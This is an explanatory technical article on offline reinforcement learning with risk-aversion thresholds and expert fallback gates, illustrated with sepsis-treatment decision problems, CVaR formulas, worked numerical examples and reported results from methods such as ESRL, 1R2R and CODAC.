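# Risk-aversion thresholds and expert supervision for learned decision policies

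## Learned policies, logged data and the role of a gate

A decision policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation in which someone has to act. Hospitals, factories and software companies keep records, or logs, of such situations, what people did and what happened next. Offline reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, computes a new policy from a fixed log without trying any action in the world. The usual reasons for this restriction, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), are that exploration may be expensive, dangerous, slow or ethically impossible. Medicine is the standard example. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that clinicians would find it hard to treat a patient even with a fully trained policy, and that using a partially trained one is out of the question.

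A policy learned from logged data may improve on existing practice in some situations and do much worse in others, and there is often too little evidence in the log to tell these situations apart. One response is to add a gate, a rule that determines whether staff carry out the learned action or fall back on the action of an "expert". Whoever deploys the policy sets the gate's strictness with a number called the risk-aversion threshold.

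### A clinic as a decision problem

A clinic treating sepsis, an overwhelming reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill, might record a patient's condition every four hours and choose doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Staff would later record how the patient fared. Researchers have trained many policies on real records of this form. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) divides each dose into five levels, giving 25 possible treatments at each decision.

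The patient's recorded condition is the *state*, and the treatment is the *action*. The *reward* is a number that scores the result. Pei and colleagues assign it only at the end of a stay, based on the outcome, while other researchers score every four-hour step by a measure of organ failure. A policy that is best for one reward may not be best for another. After each action, the patient moves to a new state with some probability, which *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* compares to a prognosis.

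A *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, the rewards, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means we assume that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. A patient's chart meets this assumption only approximately, because two patients with the same recorded numbers can differ in ways that nobody recorded.

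The *value* of a state under a policy $\pi$, written $V^\pi(s)$, is the total reward that a patient in state $s$ can expect if the staff follow $\pi$ from then on. The *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward if the staff first give treatment $a$ and follow $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$. (For long or endless processes, most authors also reduce later rewards with a discount factor, but a short hospital stay does not need one.) A treatment's Q depends on the policy that follows it. For example, a high dose of fluid may be a good choice if attentive staff will adjust it four hours later, but a poor one otherwise.

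### Why the errors gather where the log is thin

If the clinic knew the true action values under the best possible follow-up care, it could find the best policy by choosing the treatment with the highest Q in every state. But it only has estimates, and choosing the highest estimate introduces further error.

In a hypothetical example, all patients are in the same state at the last decision of their stay, so Q is the chance of recovery. The usual treatment has a true recovery rate of 80%, and the log contains 400 patients who received it, so its estimate will be close to 80%. Three other treatments each have a true rate of 70%, and the log contains only two patients for each. Both patients on a given rare treatment recover with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which makes its estimated rate 100%. The chance that this happens for at least one of the three is 1 − 0.51³, or about 87%. A program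 that picks the highest estimate would then replace the usual treatment with a worse one and overstate the worse treatment's recovery rate by 30 percentage points. With 200 patients on each of the three treatments, the program would choose a worse treatment in roughly one log in a hundred.

Each estimate in this example is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many logs, but taking the maximum introduces bias. *Self-correcting Q-Learning* (2020) states the general inequality that the expected maximum of a set of unbiased estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) calculate this gap for $m$ equally good actions whose estimates have random errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. The highest estimate then exceeds the true value by $(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average, which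 is a third for two actions and about 0.92 for the 25 sepsis treatments.

In a sequence of decisions, the error spreads to earlier steps. Many methods estimate Q at one step by adding the reward to the highest estimated Q at the next, so a lucky 100% at the last decision raises the estimated value of every earlier treatment that tends to lead there. A program that can act in the world can try the overrated action, observe a poor result and lower the estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, point out that a program limited to a fixed log cannot do this, so the overestimate is never corrected.

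Their experiments used a simulated hopping robot. In one experiment, a program controlled the robot and learned as it went, while a second program with the same learning algorithm trained on exactly the same data but never acted. The second program did markedly worse in every trial. In another experiment, a program trained on a log from a controller that had already mastered the task. The program soon drifted towards actions that the controller had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. Good logged decisions therefore don't prevent this failure by themselves, because a log with one good action per state contains almost no evidence about the alternatives.

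More data of the same kind may not help. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which performance rose with training and then collapsed, and larger logs generally did not prevent this. The useful measure is the number of records that bear on a particular action in a particular state, which can be small even in a large log. One widely used version of the sepsis data has 12,991 patient histories of ten steps each, 1,000 states and 25 treatments. It therefore has about 130,000 decisions for 25,000 combinations of state and treatment, an average of five per combination. Where clinicians favour a few treatments, the others have far fewer.

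### Behaviour policy, baseline policy and gate

The *behaviour policy* is the policy that produced the log. In the clinic, it combines the choices of every clinician on every shift, and it is usually best described by probabilities. For example, in a given state, 80% of patients might have received treatment A and 15% treatment B. The *baseline policy* is the known policy that a gate falls back on, such as the clinic's written protocol. The two policies are the same only if the staff always followed the protocol.

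*Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation* (Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple model of how clinicians choose treatments. A fixed standard of care prescribes one treatment for each state and time. The clinician follows it with probability $1-\epsilon$ and picks one of the available treatments at random with probability $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and there are 25 treatments, each alternative to the standard is chosen in 0.8% of cases, so a state with 100 logged patients contains an average of 0.8 patients per alternative. When clinicians mostly agree, their log therefore provides ample data on their usual practice but very little on any other treatment.

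The clinic is therefore left with two unsatisfactory extremes, which Pei and colleagues describe. Imitating clinicians stays close to the evidence but ignores outcomes, so it only reproduces current practice. Maximising estimated value uses the outcomes but tends to favour treatments whose value cannot be verified from the records. Checking the resulting policy on the same records is also difficult. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, a study of a treatment for breathless patients, warns that there is little confidence in the evaluation of a learned policy that departs substantially from what clinicians did. A gate lets the clinic choose a position between the two extremes, either state by state or for the policy as a whole.

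To set one, the clinic needs a way to express how sure it is, and two statistical methods for this are easy to confuse. A *posterior distribution* assigns probabilities to the possible values of an unknown quantity by combining the data with a prior, the probabilities assumed beforehand. If the clinic at first considers every recovery rate equally likely and then sees two patients out of two recover, its posterior still gives a 95% probability that the rate is anywhere from about 29% to 99%.

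The *confidence level* of a procedure is the share of all the logs the clinic might have collected for which the procedure would give a correct statement. At a 95% level, the procedure would be wrong for at most one log in twenty. This does not imply that a particular statement has a 95% probability of being true.

In the numerical case above, the rare treatment's two recoveries out of two give it an estimated recovery rate of 100%, against 80% for the usual treatment. Under the posterior, however, the probability that the rare treatment is really better is only about 49%, so a gate with a threshold above 50% will keep the usual treatment.

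A stricter gate lets through fewer harmful treatments but also refuses more real improvements, and with few patients it refuses many of them. Suppose the log has 13 patients on a new treatment, and the usual recovery rate is known to be 80%. A gate that requires a 95% posterior probability of improvement opens only if all 13 recovered, while one that requires an 80% probability opens if at least 12 did. A treatment whose true recovery rate is 70% would pass the strict gate in about 1% of logs and the looser one in about 6%. A treatment with a true rate of 90%, which the clinic would like to adopt, would pass the strict gate in only 25% of logs and the looser one in 62%.

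### Who is the "expert"?

All of this assumes that the gate has a sensible fallback. Researchers often call this fallback the expert, but they use the word for three different things.

Sonabend-W and colleagues named their method Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning (ESRL). NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, published its reviews under the same title (2020). One reviewer found the title confusing and asked "what/who is considered as the expert here", how the expert provided supervision, and whether the expert was simply the dataset. That last guess is consistent with the algorithm. For each state and time step, ESRL finds the treatment that clinicians in the log gave most often and falls back on it. No person supervises the program while it learns or when it recommends a treatment.

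An expert in this sense is a summary of the log, so it has the log's weaknesses. If clinicians gave 30% of the patients in some state treatment A and spread the other 70% thinly over 24 other treatments, the "expert" action is A, although most patients received something else. If the log contains only one patient in a state, the expert action is whatever that patient's clinician chose. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) notes that delayed charting, documentation mistakes and administrative coding can also make the recorded treatment differ from the one delivered. A policy that always gives the most common treatment may be one that no clinician ever followed, so the average outcome in the log does not measure how well that policy performs.

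A **fixed fallback policy**, such as a written protocol or the dosing software already in use, can specify an action even in states that do not appear in the log. The clinic knows exactly what the policy prescribes, but has to learn how well it performs from the log or from experience. If staff often departed from the policy, the log may contain little direct evidence of its performance.

A person consulted at the moment of decision can examine the patient, notice things missing from the chart, and answer questions about situations that arise only because the learned policy has changed the treatment. Levine and colleagues cite two theorems that show how much this can help imitation learning. Suppose a program learns from correct labels and errs with probability $\epsilon$ per decision on states like those in its training data. If the labels cover only the states in a fixed log, the best possible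 bound on the expected number of mistakes over $H$ decisions grows as $H^2\epsilon$, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where the program makes more. If someone also labels the states that the learned policy itself reaches, the bound grows as $H\epsilon$. For ten decisions and an error rate of 1%, the bounds are 1 and 0.1 expected mistakes, ignoring a constant that appears in both. The theorems assume an expert who is always right, but real clinicians make mistakes, and consulting them takes more time than looking up an entry in the log.

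A guarantee that a gated policy does "no worse than the expert" can mean no worse than the most common past treatment, the protocol, or the person on duty. A clinic could meet one of these standards and fail another. A stricter gate misses more chances to improve on the fallback, and if the fallback is a person, it also takes more of their time.

A gate that never opens leaves the clinic with the fallback and no benefit from learning, while one that always opens lets every overestimate through. Sonabend-W and colleagues claim that the sample efficiency of ESRL, roughly how much data it needs to come close to its target, does not depend on the chosen threshold or the quality of the behaviour policy. If that held for gates in general, a clinic could choose its threshold based only on how much risk it will accept. But the case of the two lucky patients suggests that coverage, meaning how often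 the log contains the states and actions that a policy would visit, must matter somewhere. Anyone who deploys a learned policy behind a gate therefore needs to know how strict the gate should be and what is still guaranteed at that setting.

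## What "risk aversion" can mean

Researchers use "risk aversion" for three different concerns that may lead a clinic to ask for a strict gate, and each needs its own kind of threshold. The log may contain too few patients to estimate a treatment's value reliably. The treatment may be well understood but uneven, so that some patients do badly even though the average outcome is good. Or the clinic may want to keep one outcome, such as a fatal reaction, below a fixed frequency regardless of the average outcome.

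*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as more is collected. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance in the world, so more data can't remove it. Offline methods often conflate the two, according to *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### Three formulas

Aversion to estimation error puts a limit $p$ on the probability, given the log, that the new action is no better than the expert's:

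$$\Pr\big(Q(s,a_{\text{new}}) \le Q(s,a_{\text{expert}}) \,\big|\, \text{log}\big) \le p.$$

The hypothesis-test gate in ESRL has a threshold of this kind. Since $Q$ is an average, the formula does not account for how much outcomes vary around it.

Aversion to spread needs a measure of how bad the bad outcomes are. The usual choice is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Let $Z$ be the outcome and $q_u(Z)$ its $u$-quantile, the lowest value that $Z$ stays at or below with probability at least $u$. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, give the definition as

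$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u(Z)\,du.$$

At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and a lower $\alpha$ is stricter. A gate based on CVaR opens if the new action's CVaR is at least as high as the expert's.

A harm cap requires the clinic to say in advance what counts as harm, for example any outcome below some value $c$, and how often it will accept one:

$$\Pr(Z < c \mid s,a) \le \delta.$$

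Once an outcome counts as harm, the cap ignores its size.

### One set of actions, three verdicts

Suppose the expert's action always yields 1, and harm means any outcome below −10. Three other actions are available.

*Illustration constructed for this reference; the figures come from no study.*

| Action | Records | Outcomes | Mean | Probability that it is no better than the expert's | CVaR at 50% | CVaR at 5% | Probability of harm |
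|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | – | always 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 1,000 | 3 or 0, equal odds | 1.5 | near 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | poorly known | 2, posterior standard deviation 1 | 0.16 | poorly known | poorly known | poorly known |
| C | 1,000 | 2 in 99% of cases, −50 in 1% | 1.48 | 0.002 | 0.96 | −8.4 | 1% |

A test at level 0.05 admits A and C and refuses B, although B has the highest estimated mean. A thousand records show beyond reasonable doubt that A and C beat the expert on average, and the test looks at nothing else. (The figure of 0.002 for C assumes a bell-shaped error. That is rough for an action whose mean depends on about ten bad outcomes. If the log contains exactly ten losses and the clinic considered every loss rate equally likely beforehand, the probability is 0.015. Both figures pass at 0.05, but at a level of 0.01 they would lead to opposite decisions.)

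CVaR at 50% rules out A, because the worst half of its outcomes are all 0. It also rules out C, but narrowly. At 5%, C's value is much lower, at −8.4, which is the average of the 1% of cases that yield −50 and another 4% that yield 2. A common shortcut, taking the mean of all outcomes at or below the 5% quantile, gives the wrong value here because that quantile is 2, so the shortcut averages every outcome and returns 1.48.

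A harm cap of 0.1% excludes C and allows A, provided that A has no outcomes other than 3 and 0. If the clinic knows A only from its records, it is hard to verify that A meets the cap. If the true probability of harm is 0.1%, a log of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no harm. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 harm-free records.

A CVaR gate admits C at levels of 52% or more, but admits A only at 75% or more. At 60%, it would admit C, the action with the rare catastrophe, and block A, the mild gamble, even though A never does worse than 0. A moderate CVaR level would therefore be the wrong choice for a clinic that wants to guard against catastrophes.

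Another few hundred records could let B pass the test if its mean stays near 2, but no number of records will get A past a CVaR gate at 50%, because that gate reflects a preference about how outcomes should be distributed across patients.

### Learning a cautious policy from a log

A program can use CVaR at a chosen level as the goal of learning, as well as to judge a finished policy. Two methods from 2021, ORAAC and CODAC, estimate the whole distribution of total reward for each action instead of only its mean, and favour actions with a high CVaR at the chosen level. This accounts for the spread of possible rewards. To deal with thin data, ORAAC keeps the policy close to the logged actions, and CODAC lowers its estimates for actions that lack support in the log.

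*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) uses a single CVaR level to penalize both variable outcomes and model uncertainty. Its method, 1R2R, trains several neural networks on the same log to predict the next state and reward. Their predictions tend to differ more where the log has little data. 1R2R then generates artificial episodes. At each step, it draws a set of possible next states from the networks, ranks them by estimated value, and continues from one of the worst fraction $\alpha$. An action can therefore have a low estimated value because its results vary or because the networks' predictions differ. The policy learns from these episodes and the real log.

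If both sources of error are bell-shaped, and value changes linearly with the next state, Rigter and colleagues show that the combined penalty depends on the two variances only through their sum:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \text{mean} - k_\alpha\,|K|\sqrt{\sigma_E^2 + \sigma_A^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_E$ measures disagreement among the networks, $\sigma_A$ measures randomness in the environment, and $K$ is the rate at which value changes with the next state. The multiplier $k_\alpha$ is about 0.80 at a level of 50% and 2.06 at 5%.

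If the clinic adds the two variances, it can't tell from the combined number whether to collect more data on action B or give up on it. A standard deviation of 1 for the mean of four outcomes suggests that single outcomes vary with a standard deviation of about 2. With $K = 1$, the formula then gives B a CVaR at 50% of $2 - 0.80\sqrt{1+4}$, or about 0.2. With 400 records and the same mean, $\sigma_E$ falls to 0.1, and the probability that B is no better than the expert's action drops from 0.16 to practically zero. But CVaR rises only to 0.4, so B is still excluded.

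In a simulated currency exchange, 1R2R scored 64.0 on the worst tenth of runs and 78.8 on average, compared with 31.4 and 99.7 without its risk weighting. The weighting roughly doubled the tail score but lowered the average by about a fifth. CODAC did slightly better on the tail, at 67.6, with an average of 74.0. In a simulator of HIV treatment, 1R2R scored 53.9 on the worst tenth, against 26.7 for CODAC and 0.5 for ORAAC. But RAMBO, a pessimistic method that optimizes only the average, reached 52.5, so most of 1R2R's lead over the older risk-averse methods may not come from aversion to spread.

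On robot tasks without randomness, and so with no spread to avoid, training without the risk weighting diverged for several logs. This supports the claim that aversion to the networks' disagreement keeps the policy near the data. The method was less reliable on logs that mixed mediocre and expert behaviour. For a simulated walking robot under strong disturbances, it scored 10.8 on the worst tenth, while a simpler method that imitates the log as it learns scored 60.2.

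Rigter and colleagues chose the risk level for each task by running policies in the simulator and keeping the level that performed best. A clinic cannot do this, so the scores show how the method performs with a well-chosen level, but not how to choose that level from logged data. They suggest separate settings for the two kinds of uncertainty as future work.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) describes a program with two numerical settings. One determines how well a probability distribution must explain the data to count as plausible, and the other is the CVaR level. The program chooses the decision with the best worst case over all plausible distributions. It was tested on a small driving task with a fixed log. In this task, a short route crosses three hazardous cells and ends in a crash in about 27% of drives, but is still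 the better route on average. The log covers the safe cells well but includes only a few visits to each hazardous cell.

A planner that optimised CVaR using the single best estimate of each crash rate took the short route whenever the log contained no crash, because its estimate of the danger was then zero. If each cell has a 10% crash rate, four visits to one of them will include no crash in 66% of logs. The planner with both settings never crashed, whether the log held few visits or many. The task is tiny and was designed to produce this failure, and the result comes with no formal guarantee. Still, it shows that a strict CVaR level gives no protection against a danger missing from the estimates.

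### Per step or per episode

For a sequence of decisions, "the worst 10%" is also ambiguous because it can refer to each step or to the whole episode. *Dynamic* risk applies CVaR again at every step, while *static* risk applies it once to the episode's total.

The difference between applying CVaR at every step and applying it once to the total grows quickly with episode length. Suppose each of ten decisions independently has a 10% chance of losing 1. CVaR at 10%, applied at every step, treats each loss as certain and values the episode at −10, an outcome with a probability of one in ten billion. Applied once to the total, it gives about −2.8.

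Static risk is easier to explain to a hospital board but harder to optimise, because the best policy may depend on the rewards so far as well as the present state. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) handles this by adding a running budget to the state. Two patients with identical charts today could then receive different treatments because one had a better week. 1R2R avoids this by optimising dynamic risk, although the paper reports static scores on the grounds that dynamic ones are hard to interpret.

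ORAAC and CODAC apply CVaR to the estimated future total at each state, which doesn't exactly fit either definition. Luo and colleagues cite counterexamples in which choosing actions this way reaches neither the static nor the dynamic optimum.

Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, optimise static risk from a log and add a second dial. Their Mean-CVaR objective is

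$$\omega\,\mathbb{E}[Z] + (1-\omega)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z),$$

where a weight $\omega$ of 1 gives the ordinary mean and 0 gives pure CVaR. A separate penalty keeps the policy near the logged actions. They trained policies to divide money between US shares, gold and cash on the first 80% of twenty years of prices, and tested them on the rest. The CVaR level was 20%, and scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for the policy that supplied the data.

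| Weight on the mean ($\omega$) | Average score in the test period | CVaR at 20% in the test period |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 96.3 | 5.8 |
| 0.4 | 94.3 | 11.7 |
| 0.2 | 84.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.0 | 87.4 | 33.2 |

Lowering the weight has the intended effect, but unevenly. Going from 1.0 to 0.4 lowers the average by 5 points and raises the tail score by 11, and the next step lowers the average by about 10 and raises the tail score by 19. The tail score also varies more across training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7 at a weight of 1.0 and 40.6 at 0. A deployer who trains one policy at the strictest setting therefore can't rely on getting the tail score in the last row.

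In the HIV simulator, with a CVaR level of 10%, risk aversion improved their best offline method's average score from 71.8 to 76.0 and its tail score from 37.3 to 43.7. Their comparison does not include 1R2R.

In *RAMAC*, Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2025) also combine CVaR with a penalty for departing from the log, but use a more flexible model of the logged behaviour. ORAAC stays close to the log by adding a limited correction to an imitated action. They argue that this correction can still push the policy outside the data when the imitated action lies near the edge. They also argue that the penalty makes CVaR more stable, because the estimated tail is least reliable for actions outside the data.

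Modelling and penalising the whole distribution is a disadvantage if the deployer cares only about the average. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) tested this on factory scheduling by replacing a penalty on estimated means with CODAC's penalty on entire distributions, and the average gap to the reference schedules grew by 1.59%.

### Why the tail needs so much data

CVaR at 5% uses one record in twenty. With 1,000 records for action C, the estimate uses 50, and only about ten of those contain the loss. Another log of the same size could easily contain 13 losses instead of 10. The three extra losses would lower the estimated mean by 0.16 and the estimated CVaR by 3.1, about twenty times as much.

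The factor of twenty is $1/\alpha$, which also appears in Wang and colleagues' bound on how far their learned policy can fall short of the best policy under the same risk measure. For static CVaR, the statistical part of the bound is proportional to $1/\alpha$ and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of logged episodes. To keep that part constant while moving from the mean to CVaR at 5%, a clinic would need 400 times as many episodes.

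An upper bound of this kind may be pessimistic. Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound that no algorithm can beat, but it doesn't show whether the upper bound is pessimistic for CVaR. With ten decisions, the lower bound's risk-dependent factor is zero for every CVaR level below 95%.

Risk aversion can also make a policy harder to learn. In the standard method that Luo and colleagues examine, a program runs a batch of episodes, keeps the worst fraction $\alpha$, and adjusts the policy according to how far each of these falls below the $\alpha$-quantile. In their maze experiment, a batch had 50 episodes and $\alpha$ was 10%, so each update used five episodes. Early in training, the agent wandered until time ran out in most episodes and earned the same low total. When the worst five totals are equal, none falls below the quantile, so the update is zero. The method never learned a reasonable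 policy in this maze.

Action A has the same flat tail. Its CVaR is 0 at any level up to 50%, and would still be 0 if its better outcome rose from 3 to 30. Moghimi and Ku's weight on the mean restores some of the information that CVaR ignores. In the portfolio task, over the period used for training, a weight of 0.2 produced a better tail score than pure CVaR (28.6 against 22.7), even though pure CVaR optimizes that score directly. On a simulated hopping robot, even the mixed objective lowered the tail score, from 56.6 without risk aversion to 43.4. Moghimi and Ku suggest that noisy estimates of the lowest quantiles are responsible.

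Luo and colleagues propose a different remedy. Their policy mixes a cautious component with one that maximises the average and can learn from every episode. It learns how much weight to give each component in each state. In the maze, where they supplied the average-maximising component in advance, the policy learned to take the safe route. They expect the approach to suit problems that call for caution in only some states, such as when a patient's readings have triggered a warning. In their experiments, they could run new episodes whenever they needed more bad outcomes, whereas a clinic with a fixed log has only those its past patients suffered.

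## A significance level as the gate

ESRL guards only against estimation error. Sonabend-W and colleagues put a limit $\alpha$ on the posterior probability that a new treatment is no better than the usual one, and apply it separately at every state and time step. They call this a hypothesis test, with "no better" as the null hypothesis. The meaning of $\alpha$ depends on the prior because the prior affects the posterior probability.

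### From the log to a gated policy

The program first computes a posterior distribution over entire Markov decision processes. For each state and treatment, it counts how often patients moved to each next state and combines the counts with a Dirichlet prior, which has the same effect as adding a few imaginary patients to the log. It handles rewards similarly, with a bell-shaped distribution of unknown mean and spread. It then draws $K$ complete sets of transition probabilities and rewards from the posterior. Each set is a *model*, one version of the clinic consistent with the data. The models' estimates are similar for common treatments and differ widely for rare ones.

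The program divides the models into two groups and works backwards from the last decision. At each state and time step, it does the following:

1. It calculates the Q of every treatment in every model, assuming that staff follow the gated policy from the next step on.
2. Each model in the first group votes for the treatment with the highest Q. The treatment with the most votes becomes the candidate.
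3. In the second group, the program counts the models in which the candidate's Q is no higher than that of the expert's action, the treatment most common in the log for that state and step.
4. If the share of such models is below $\alpha$, the candidate enters the policy. Otherwise the expert's action does.

With $\hat\mu$ for the candidate, $\pi$ for the expert's action and $I_2$ for the second group of models, the share is

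$$\hat p(s,t) = \frac{1}{|I_2|}\sum_{k \in I_2} \mathbf{1}\Big\{Q^{(k)}_t(s,\hat\mu) \le Q^{(k)}_t(s,\pi)\Big\}.$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 effectively removes the test and leaves only the vote. Sonabend-W and colleagues call this special case offline PSRL, after posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, a method for programs that can act in the world.

Working backwards through a gated policy helps keep lucky estimates from spreading to earlier steps. If ESRL rejects an overrated treatment, the earlier Q values use the expert's action instead, so the error doesn't reach them. However, the gate can miss treatments that work only in combination. Suppose drug A helps today only if drug B follows tomorrow, and the log contains few patients on B. The gate rejects B, which leaves A with no advantage, so the policy keeps the usual treatment on both days.

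Choosing the candidate with one group of models and testing it with another also prevents a bias in the candidate's favour. If the program drew a single model and used it for both steps, the candidate would be the best treatment in that model, so its Q could never be lower than that of the expert's action. Apart from ties, every new treatment would pass. With hundreds of models the bias is much smaller, but it remains. Testing with fresh models removes it and makes the test independent of the vote, which the proofs require.

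However, both groups of models come from the same log, so if two patients on a rare treatment recovered by luck, every model reflects those two recoveries. Splitting the patients instead would give the program a second, independent estimate of how well the treatment works. When only the models are split, the prior is the clinic's only protection against overrating a treatment because a few patients were lucky.

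In its last step, the published algorithm selects a single sampled model by vote and deploys that model's policy. In some states, the treatment under that policy can differ from the candidate that passed the test.

### One state worked through

Suppose the candidate's estimated gain over the expert's action is 0.5, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.4. If the posterior is bell-shaped, the null probability is $\Phi(-0.5/0.4)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 0.106, so a gate at 0.05 keeps the expert's action even though the candidate is probably better. If more records arrive and the estimated gain does not change, the standard deviation falls with the square root of their number:

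| Records, relative to the first log | Standard deviation | Null probability | Action at α = 0.1 | Action at α = 0.05 | Action at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.106 | expert's | expert's | expert's |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.039 | new | new | expert's |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.006 | new | new | new |

For a gain of 0.5, lowering the significance level from 0.05 to 0.01 doubles the number of records the gate requires. Halving the gain to 0.25 quadruples that number at any significance level below 0.5.

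The program estimates null probabilities by counting models, so strict thresholds also need many models. *Code for Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning (ESRL)*, by Sonabend, Lu and colleagues, gives an example command that draws 250 models for training. If half of these are used for the test, the candidate passes a threshold of 0.01 only if at most one of the 125 models favours the expert's action. With the null probability of 0.006 in the last row, two or more models would favour it in about 18% of runs, and the program would keep the expert's action because of an unlucky draw. Drawing more models fixes this and requires more computing time but no new patients.

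One reviewer of Sonabend-W and colleagues' paper thought it more natural to keep the expert's action if the confidence intervals of the two actions overlap significantly. In their response, published by NeurIPS, Sonabend-W and colleagues call this rule equivalent to theirs because any confidence interval corresponds to a test. That is true of an interval for the difference between the actions, but not of two separate intervals. If the two estimates are independent and equally uncertain, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the null probability falls to about 0.003. A clinic that required the intervals not to overlap would therefore be using a far stricter gate than $\alpha = 0.05$. Comparing the actions within each model also reduces the effect of some errors. If both treatments lead to the same later states, errors in the value of those states affect both Q values alike and largely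 cancel.

### Riverswim: a good expert with noise

Sonabend-W and colleagues first tested ESRL on Riverswim, a small simulated task. A swimmer starts each of 20 steps at one of six positions along a river and tries to move left or right. Moving left always works, but moving right can fail. Swimming left at the far left earns a reward of 0.005, while swimming right at the far right earns 1 with probability 0.6. The best policy earns about 2 per episode, but a program trained on little data from the far right may learn to take the small, certain reward on the left.

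They trained an expert policy over 10,000 episodes, then generated logs in which a random action replaced the expert's with probability $\epsilon$. In the main comparison, each log had 200 episodes and $\epsilon$ varied. They trained ESRL with $\alpha$ at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, ran each learned policy for 10,000 new episodes, and repeated the whole process 50 times.

ESRL did well across the range of noise levels. When the log contained almost only the expert's choices, the stricter thresholds worked well because the policy nearly always copied the expert. Q-learning, whether with a table or a neural network, mostly had too little data to learn a good policy. The evidence on value iteration, which plans with a single estimated model, and on offline PSRL is less clear. The paper reports that both did well once $\epsilon$ exceeded 0.01, but also that they generally failed in a comparison at $\epsilon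 = 0.05$.

For example, at the third position from the left, early in an episode, the average over 250 models favoured swimming left, even though the log had 1,000 episodes. The posteriors for the two directions overlapped heavily, so the test kept the expert's action of swimming right, which is also the best action.

Sonabend-W and colleagues conclude that ESRL is robust to the quality of the behaviour policy, but they varied only the noise around a well-trained expert. With two actions, a random choice matches the expert half the time, so even at $\epsilon = 0.5$ the expert's action makes up 75% of the log. The most common action is therefore still the expert's, and a program that always chooses it will perform well. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the log, also did well on Riverswim, according to the response to reviewers. The experiment shows that the gate can avoid making a good policy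 worse. Testing whether it can improve on a bad policy would require a log from an expert who regularly chooses the wrong action.

### Sepsis: a gate that hardly opens

The second experiment used the sepsis log of 12,991 patient histories, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. Sonabend-W and colleagues grouped patients into 1,000 states using 46 recorded features. They used an organ failure score as the reward, reversed and rescaled so that higher is better.

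ESRL hardly departed from the physicians' policy. In one common state, the physicians' treatment and the candidate both had many records, and the gate opened at every threshold tested. In a rare state, the two posteriors were almost identical, so there was no reason to deviate. Value iteration and the two versions of Q-learning, which had no gate, departed more often, and their estimated values were much lower than the physicians'. Sonabend-W and colleagues attribute this to a log that is probably too small for so many states and treatments. If so, the data can't support a better policy than the physicians', and the gate correctly keeps ESRL close to theirs.

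Counts from another study of clinical records may explain why the gate would stay shut. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) reports that treatments chosen by ordinary, ungated reinforcement learning had an average of 5.3 records per state, compared with 138.2 for the clinicians' most common choices. With these counts, a test at 0.05 would require an estimated gain of about 0.73 standard deviations of a single patient's outcome, ignoring the prior and any uncertainty about later steps. Few changes of dose are likely to help that much. Two policies in the same study were limited in how far they could depart from the clinicians' choices, and they chose treatments with about 56 and 61 records per state. With 61 records, a gain of 0.25 standard deviations would be enough.

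The sepsis values are estimates from sampled models, and nobody treated patients with the learned policies. The estimates use the same kind of Bayesian model that produced the ESRL policy, and the prior strongly influences them for rare treatments. If the evaluation models were fitted to the test patients alone, they had about 26,000 decisions for 25,000 combinations of state and treatment, so some of the apparent harm from ungated learning could come from the prior. The failure of the ungated methods is plausible given how they handle sparse data, but the experiment can't show how much harm they would cause.

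Other researchers reached the opposite conclusion about sepsis. *Smart Imitator* reports an estimated mortality of 11.87% for its best policy and 21.36% for clinicians. It also evaluates the policies by importance sampling, which gives more weight to logged patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would be about as informative, was 860 for the best policy and 37,915 for the clinicians, so the apparent improvement rests on a small part of the log.

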